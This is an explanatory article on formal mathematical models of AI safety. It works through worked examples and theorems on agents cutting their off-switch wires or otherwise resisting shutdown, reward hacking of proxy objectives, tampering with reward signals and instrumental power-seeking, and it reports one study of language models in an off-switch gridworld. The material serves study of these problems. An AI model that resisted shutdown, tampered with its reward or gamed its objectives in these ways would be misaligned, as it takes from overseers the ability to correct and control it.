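# Formal mathematical models of AI safety problems: what they achieved and where they stalled

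## What a formal model of a safety problem contains

A formal model of an AI safety problem, or formalism for short, is a mathematical description of a worry about advanced AI, such as the worry that a system will pursue a badly stated goal or resist shutdown. Its definitions are precise enough that researchers can prove theorems about them. People have built such models since the 2000s, mostly from existing concepts in decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. Formal models are attractive because nobody can safely release a very powerful system to test whether it obeys, and a proof doesn't require that test. It is harder to judge how far a proof applies outside its model, and a very small model is the best place to start.

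### A cleaning robot and its off switch

In this example, a robot cleans an office floor and has an off switch. Time runs in one-minute steps. The robot is in one of three states: running with a working switch, running with a dead switch, or off. While running, it can either clean or cut the wire behind the switch. In each minute that it cleans with a working switch, there is a 10% chance that somebody presses the switch, which turns the robot off permanently. Cutting the wire takes one minute, during which the robot doesn't clean and, to keep the calculation simple, nobody presses the switch. Each minute of cleaning earns a reward of 1, and any other minute earns 0.

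That is already a complete Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, lists the parts of an MDP as states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. If people were more likely to press the switch after three noisy mornings in a row, three states would not be enough, and the modeller would have to add the record of noise to the state.

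A policy is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each state. The two policies to compare here are always cleaning and leaving the switch alone, and cutting the wire first and then cleaning forever. Comparing them requires a single number for each endless stream of rewards, which modellers usually get by discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains a second interpretation of γ, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of moving permanently into a "death" state with no reward.

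If γ = 0.9 and the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected discounted reward V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V. The robot gets a reward of 1 now and then faces the same prospects again, multiplied by 0.9 for the discount and by 0.9 for the chance that nobody has pressed the switch. So V = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. If the robot cuts the wire, it earns nothing in the first minute and 1 a minute ever after, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cutting the wire is worth more, although the reward function does not include the switch and nobody gave the robot a wish to survive. The chance of being switched off reduces the value of future rewards just as the discount does, and cutting the wire removes that reduction. A more short-sighted robot, with γ below about 0.76, does better by leaving the switch alone. At γ = 0.5, for example, leaving it alone is worth about 1.8 and cutting the wire is worth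 1.

Each of these values is an expected utility, which is the average score over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that picking the policy with the highest expected reward is an instance of the maximum expected utility principle from decision theory. Some safety models replace rewards for single steps with a utility function that scores a whole history.

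Real robots seldom know the full state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only clues, and its policy chooses an action based on the clues so far, usually by assigning probabilities to whatever is hidden. Suppose the cleaning robot cannot tell whether the wire to its switch has already come loose, and gives this probability q. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10q + 5.3(1 − q), while cutting the wire is still worth 9, so cutting is better unless q is above about 79%. Two identical robots in identical offices could therefore treat their switches differently because they hold different beliefs, which nobody in the office can observe.

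### From AIXI to the safety papers

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes a turn in the 2000s away from speculative futurism and towards models of AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. The most ambitious of these agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate, rather than with an MDP. It treats each environment as a hypothesis and gives it a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments start with far more weight than complicated ones. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward across all the environments.

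*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under its initial weighting of environments. AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. The report also describes two limitations. No computer can run AIXI, and because AIXI considers only computable environments, it cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts in. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses the second limitation.

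AIXI gave safety researchers a way to reason about a very capable agent before anyone had built one. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list versions of the framework for agents that modify themselves, tamper with their own observations or make copies of themselves. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, used AIXI to define an agent's death, for example. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the probability that the agent is dead and so receives no observation. They proved that, for an agent that maximises value, death in this sense is equivalent to a permanent state with reward 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are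 negative.

The cleaning robot shows why, again at γ = 0.9. Subtracting 2 from the robot's rewards means that a minute of cleaning earns −1 and cutting the wire earns −2. If the off state also drops to −2, both policies lose exactly 20, and cutting is still better, at −11 against −14.7 for leaving the switch alone. But if the off state keeps its reward of 0, as death does in AIXI, leaving the switch alone is worth −5.3 against −11 for cutting, and a robot that could press its own switch would do so at once. Martin and colleagues tentatively proposed using this effect as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. They conceded that a suicidal agent is also a hazard.

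Between 2014 and 2017, several groups published research agendas on AI safety. One recurring topic was corrigibility, the property of tolerating or assisting human attempts to correct, alter or shut down an agent. The early agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focused on mathematical foundations, and Everitt and colleagues describe how later agendas tried to turn "lofty" questions into concrete machine-learning problems. The gridworlds belong to this later phase. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells with two scores, a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted.

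### Existential safety and prepotence

Most of this research is motivated by the prospect of a catastrophe far worse than an office robot that nobody can switch off. Existential safety means avoiding human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider only extinction, because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it matters.

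"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" uses the term "prepotent" for the kind of AI that could cause human extinction. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as significantly as everything people have done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation must also be one that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. Steering the change in a different direction does not count as stopping it.

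Prepotent AI need not be smarter than people in every respect. A virus can kill a far more complicated organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think that AI that replicated and consumed physical resources that quickly would qualify as prepotent. So might AI that could persuade nations to hand over control of their resources. They call prepotent AI "misaligned" only if its deployment would leave the human species unable to survive, though they expect that an arbitrary prepotent system would most likely do that. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars, so a large and unstoppable change to the Earth could kill us in many ways. Developers don't choose their systems arbitrarily, however, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would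 be enough.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This resembles the requirement in prepotence that the AI be unstoppable, but has no condition on scale.

The robot's off-switch problem, with one machine and one button, is much narrower than either definition. Critch and Krueger allow for catastrophes that no single system causes, where many systems interact with each other and with people. Their own definition is also in words, and they acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether system A "brings about" an unlivable Earth if A builds system B and B makes the Earth unlivable. Anyone who claims that a system will not bring about such conditions has to settle that first.

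### Four questions for any formalism

A formal model of a safety problem needs definitions, assumptions, a proven result, and an explanation of how the agent in the model relates to a trained neural network, the kind of program that developers build. If any of these is missing, even a correct theorem may not protect anyone.

If γ is 0.7 in the robot example, leaving the switch alone is worth 2.70 and cutting the wire is worth 2.33. This gives a small theorem that a robot maximising its expected discounted reward never cuts the wire. The proof is correct and takes two lines of arithmetic.

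The people in the office want to be able to stop the robot, and an intact wire doesn't guarantee that. A robot that backs into a corner with its switch against the wall is just as hard to stop as one that has cut the wire, but the three-state model leaves this case out. Writing on the larger problem of loss of control also has trouble with definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature and found too much variety for a common, clear definition of the term. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), existing work often leaves "control" itself undefined.

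The 10% chance that somebody presses the switch is an assumption. At 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 2.27, just below the 2.33 for cutting it. So the guarantee fails when people press the switch twice as often, which is presumably when they need it most. In a more ambitious example, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of getting itself shut down. An AI strong enough to break out of its inner box would then go straight for the shutdown button, which would warn its developers. An "informal theorem" concludes that nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous capabilities. It assumes, among other things, that developers will try an AI strong enough to escape but too weak to be dangerous before they try anything stronger, that this AI will immediately press the button, and that the developers will then stop. The paper lists these assumptions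 openly and grants that they are "rather strong". The last one is a forecast of how people behave under competition, which can't be proved mathematically.

A theorem can also prove less than its wording suggests. Suppose the manufacturer assures the office that the robot will cut its wire only if doing so raises its expected reward. That is true of every reward maximiser by definition, so the assurance rules out nothing. Similarly, Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy, including one that always repeats the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

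For any policy that a computer can follow, they also constructed an admissible set of starting weights under which AIXI sticks to that policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it. These weights heavily favour a world that looks ordinary until the agent deviates from the policy, and then gives zero reward forever. An agent that never deviates gets no evidence against such a world. AIXI is still optimal in the sense that Genewein and colleagues describe, because that optimality is explicitly relative to the starting weights, but its behaviour then depends mostly on the choice of weights.

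A theorem about an optimal policy applies to a trained neural network only to the extent that training has produced something close to that policy, and a theorem about a learning rule applies only to the extent that the code follows the rule. Leike and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with an off switch. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Its path runs through a tile that, half of the time, freezes it until the episode ends, but it can take a detour to press a button that disables the freezing. Earlier theoretical work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted that the agent's response to interruptions would depend on its learning algorithm. An algorithm that learns only from the behaviour it carries out, including interruptions, may learn to avoid them, while one that estimates the value of the best actions regardless of what it did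 should be indifferent.

Leike and colleagues trained a network of each kind. The first, A2C, learned to press the button. The second, Rainbow, ignored the interruptions as predicted, but only after a small change to the code. When an interruption overrode the agent's move, the program had to learn from the move that took place, not the one the agent had proposed. Without this change, the theorem would not have applied to the network. Leike and colleagues also cautioned that a test suite can reveal problems but cannot prove that there are none. They suggested formal verification, meaning machine-checked proof that a system as modelled meets its specification, as one possible complement.

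Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later ran language models through text versions of the same gridworlds. On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 41 on the hidden measure of safety, about the highest score possible, while GPT-5-mini scored −18. Despite its score, the Qwen model was not the agent that safety researchers had hoped for. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, when the shutdown came, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The prompt explained neither the goal nor the tiles, so the mistake doesn't count much against the model.

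## Proxy objectives: theorems on what goes wrong when the goal is misstated

A proxy is the objective that designers give an agent, as opposed to the one they mean. In one case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course, because the power-ups earned points. This is called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds, one where the scoring rule is flawed and another where the rule is reasonable but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to prove when optimising a proxy does harm, and how much.

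### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A tie under either function doesn't count. An unhackable pair of reward functions is uninteresting if either function is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order).

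Suppose an office robot has three programs. A thorough clean is worth 10 a day to the people in the office, a quick clean is worth 6, and staying on the charger is worth 0. The proxy is an inspector's score of 10 for a spotless floor and 0 otherwise, so the three programs score 10, 0 and 0. The true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair because the proxy never ranks a worse program above a better one. The proxy is not trivial, since it ranks the thorough clean above the other two programs, and it is not equivalent to the true reward, since it gives a quick clean the same score as no clean.

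Suppose the robot can also toss a coin every morning to choose between the thorough program and the charger. On average, this is worth 5 a day and scores 5 points. Switching from quick cleaning to the coin toss raises the robot's score from 0 to 5 but lowers its true value from 6 to 5, so the pair has become hackable. Awarding points for a quick clean solves the problem only if the award is exactly 6, which makes the proxy the same as the true reward. At 4 points, the coin toss still scores higher than a quick clean and is still worth less. At 8 points, a quick clean every day scores higher than a thorough clean on 70% of days with the robot on the charger for the rest, but is worth less.

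Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. In any finite MDP, if two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), then either one is trivial or the two are equivalent. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum over state-action pairs, where each pair's reward is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it. This sum is linear in the visit counts. If two nonconstant linear functions increase in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because these sets still leave room to vary the policy slightly in every direction.

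Finite sets of policies are different, as the three programs showed. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set always allows a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small oversight in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The same paper extends the theory to an agent that has the right reward function but a wrong world model. Reversed rankings are again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and here even a finite set gives no general guarantee of avoiding them.

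The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, even when missing them is harmless, as when a robot learning to wash dishes misses a chance to solve climate change. The researchers still conclude that a reward function for a narrow task is almost certain to be hackable as a proxy for everything people value. They therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

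### Objectives that leave things out

Hackability concerns the order of policies, so it doesn't measure the damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the damage from the most familiar mistake, leaving out something people want. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only J < L attributes. A robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

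Their example is a system that recommends online content. The attributes are ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. Utility starts at 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so anyone who checked only the early results would approve of the proxy. Utility then drops to 14.1, with revenue and quality at 7.1 each and the other two at 0.

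Whenever an omitted attribute is above its floor, the robot can lower it a little and spend the freed resources on something in the proxy. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true utility can fall below any chosen level if the floor of one omitted attribute is low enough. Breathable air, for example, has a very low floor. The main condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses.

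They also found two solutions. If the robot can hold all the omitted attributes constant, which is the idea behind impact measures, gains in a well-chosen proxy are real gains. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment. This is safe if the robot changes the world slowly compared with people's reactions, doesn't waste resources and doesn't obstruct the replacement. If the robot may waste resources, the best strategy against the worst case is to switch it off at once. Both solutions need information that the original designers lacked. The first requires a way to identify the omitted attributes, and the second requires knowing how much each attribute matters in the current state.

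### Heavy-tailed errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, rather than writing down a list of attributes, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. To limit how much the language model exploits errors in the reward model, they subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the base model they began with. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the base model give to an answer x.

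In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy reward U as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They found that whether this penalty is enough depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose the base model has a 1/x² chance of giving an answer whose error exceeds x, so one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the base model, raises the average proxy reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.08. An error of a million in one answer out of 100,000 produces the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00015. If the error had a light tail, with a chance of e⁻ˣ instead of 1/x², either strategy would have a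 divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues proved the general version. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If true utility is light-tailed, such policies end up no better than the base model. But if utility and the proxy's error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome can be worse in a similar model. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

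Independence between the goal and the error is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and found that when the goal and the error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect.

To see which tail real systems have, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used the models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 16,000 strings generated by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 units and reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, though the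 experiment measured rewards rather than errors, and future sources of reward may differ. The theorem also covers only which policies exist. Training might not find the catastrophic ones, and a bounded reward function rules them out.

### A positive result for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary circumstances. In traffic, for example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter journey times. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as typical human driving. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway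 traffic speed up but left cars on the ramps stuck.

This weaker definition allows a guarantee. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state-action pair. It equals the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, weighted by how often the new policy visits each pair, minus one. With r = 0.8, G = 1.8 and χ² = 4, the true reward improves by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If χ² rises to 9 while r and G stay the same, the guaranteed improvement falls to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

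This penalty punishes rare behaviour much more heavily than the usual KL penalty in RLHF. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence fell from 0.08 to 0.00015, but χ² stayed at about 100. The penalty also compares the situations that policies reach, not just the actions they choose. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step looks similar to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing situations is equivalent to comparing actions.

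The table below gives the true reward in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
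| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | none |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every experiment, although in the pandemic simulator it achieved little of the possible improvement. These results use the best penalty strength among those tried, and picking the best requires knowing the true reward. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues could also hack with enough optimisation.

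The strength of the penalty depends on r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody has written down outside a simulator. People could still estimate r by rating a sample of the base policy's behaviour, because r is defined only over that behaviour. But a sample can miss the rare events that matter for existential safety. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million steps, with a true reward of minus a million, and the proxy scores the disaster as average. A sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no disaster, so the raters might measure r as 0.8 when its real value is below 0.001.

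Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They found a formula for this worst case, which gives a tighter bound (0.92 instead of 0.75 in the example above). In five environments, their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. The designer still has to choose r. For state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad, so both guarantees cover only policies that avoid such pairs.

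### What behaviour reveals about preferences

An AI might instead learn the true objective by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that explains their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a "planner", a function that turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line,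 because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy.

Someone who eats cake at work every afternoon may love cake and be good at getting what they want, or may care mostly about their health and have little willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy and can predict every action, so further observation wouldn't show which explanation is right.

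Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour fails because the simplest ones are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is that they value performing each action they happen to perform. Both add almost nothing to a bare description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of human desires and biases takes much longer to write down. The realistic account also has an alternative of nearly the same complexity, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner minimises it instead of maximising it. This alternative predicts identical behaviour but gives the person exactly opposite preferences. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages make the realistic account the shortest.

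Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about how people err or what they value, which no observation can supply. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. An AI that relies on this assumption will mistake people's systematic errors for preferences. Assistance games, in which an AI tries to serve a person whose goals it doesn't know, also need such an assumption.

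### Tampering with the reward signal

Even a correct reward function has to run on some computer, and a capable agent may be able to change what it computes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed this problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximises and the other relevant variables. Arrows show which variables can affect others and what the agent knows when it makes each decision. Influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), earlier researchers had relied on philosophical arguments or built a separate model for each kind of tampering. With causal influence diagrams, researchers can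 read the possible incentives directly from the graph.

Their example is a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks. Two parameters set the reward for each, and at first they wrongly reward rocks. Visiting a tile that represents the user corrects both parameters, but the agent can also flip either one by standing on its tile. Two of the paths from the agent's first action to its next reward are:

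- action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → reward parameters → reward

The designers intended only the first. The second means that tampering may increase the agent's reward, and here it does. The optimal agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 2 points a step, while the intended reward is 0. In general, a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the change might not affect the reward. If there is no path and the diagram is correct, there is no incentive.

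One remedy is to have the agent evaluate future states with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from a future change. However, if the agent foresees how a change would alter its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the change. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its present reward function would govern all its future actions, it no longer has this reason, and it ends up gathering diamonds. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the parameters don't themselves affect the world. The second assumption fails if, for example, others would cooperate more readily with an agent that had a different reward function.

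Another remedy is to have the agent treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and learn about it from people. Corrupting the evidence would then hinder that learning, although forcefully interrogating the user might not. Since the agent never observes the intended reward, the designer has to specify how people's feedback relates to it, which is another of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

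### Bounds that can be estimated

These theorems explain how proxies fail, but bounding the harm requires some knowledge of the true objective. Research on this has narrowed more than it has stalled, and now focuses on how much a developer can guarantee from a limited set of human judgements.

Some recent work describes how the true reward changes as a proxy is optimised more strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. A developer who could measure the true reward at a few strengths would know roughly where to stop. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a way to estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the base model's answers alone. This requires a "gold" reward model that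 scores answers correctly, and the paper acknowledges that developers only have proxies trained on limited and noisy data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes that limit in the theory by treating the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as two separate budgets.

Other researchers use pessimism, which means giving an answer the lowest reward that the data allow. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a system generates N answers and picks the one with the best score after a deduction for unfamiliarity. In a simplified linear model, the bound on its error does not grow with N. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a bound for a method that trains directly on people's preferences. The bound depends on the estimation error and on how well the data cover the best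 policy's behaviour. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which pessimism fails completely, because it gives both available answers a reward of zero and so can't identify a good one.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closest to a direct guarantee. It uses human feedback to correct a proxy, and its main theorem shows that the optimal policy for the repaired proxy is at least as good as the reference policy, which rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. This guarantee is useful when the reference policy is safe and people can judge the alternatives. For plans whose consequences nobody can judge, the feedback would lack the information the guarantee needs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions in what sense a true reward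 exists when nobody supplies it directly. Most experiments assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other.

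## Power-seeking: theorems on why capable agents might resist control

The cleaning robot did better by cutting the wire to its off switch, although it was rewarded only for cleaning. It would also have done better by cutting the wire if it were rewarded for sorting the post or guarding the door, because it can't do those things when it is off either. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 generalised this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that a few means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. If so, people could not count on being able to switch off a capable agent with bad goals.

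Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines two claims, that power would help agents with most goals and that most agents would therefore pursue it. Thorstad uses an example to show that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too.

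### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the thesis into theorems about Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a fixed environment.

Suppose the office robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on. Switching off leads to one final state, while staying on lets the robot choose among three final states, in which it mops the kitchen, patrols the lobby or sits on its charger forever. Each of the four states gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the robot is very patient, with γ close to 1, only the final state's reward affects its choice. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 99 final states instead of three, it would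 be optimal in 99 cases out of 100. A robot with γ near 0 compares only the rewards of the next minute, so staying on and switching off are equally likely to be optimal.

Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state s as the average value that it could attain from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average per step. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot's power when off is 1/2, the average of one draw. Once it has chosen to stay on, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

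The main argument doesn't need independent rewards. Suppose off is worth 10, the kitchen 5, the lobby 3 and the charger 0, so the robot prefers to be off. Swapping the 10 with any of the other three numbers gives a reward function under which the robot prefers to stay on. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four states, 6 make the robot prefer to be off and 18 make it prefer to stay on. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

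In larger environments, Turner and colleagues compare the discounted visit counts, one for each state, that each action makes available. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every set of visit counts available after action A into one available after action B, and that no third action leads to the same states. A policy's value depends only on its visit counts and the rewards, so if a reward function favours A, swapping the rewards within those pairs of states gives one that favours B. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the ways to rearrange a reward function's values across states, at least as many favour B as favour A.

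"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An agent can't leave the off state, so if it could otherwise settle in at least two other states, most ways of rearranging the rewards among states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a nearby ghost ends the game, while any other move keeps thousands of final outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to dodge the ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score.

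The theorems don't cover resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents. One agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. The action that leads to more power also isn't always the one that most reward functions favour, because an action can raise the average by being far better for a few reward functions and slightly worse for the rest.

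### Imperfect agents and trained agents

Because real agents are rarely optimal, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. They treat a decision-maker as a procedure that takes some settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from death to survival if rearranging the settings turns every choice of death into a choice of survival. If n rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In a Pac-Man game with three outcomes, a ghost (death), a cherry and an apple (both survival), n is 2.

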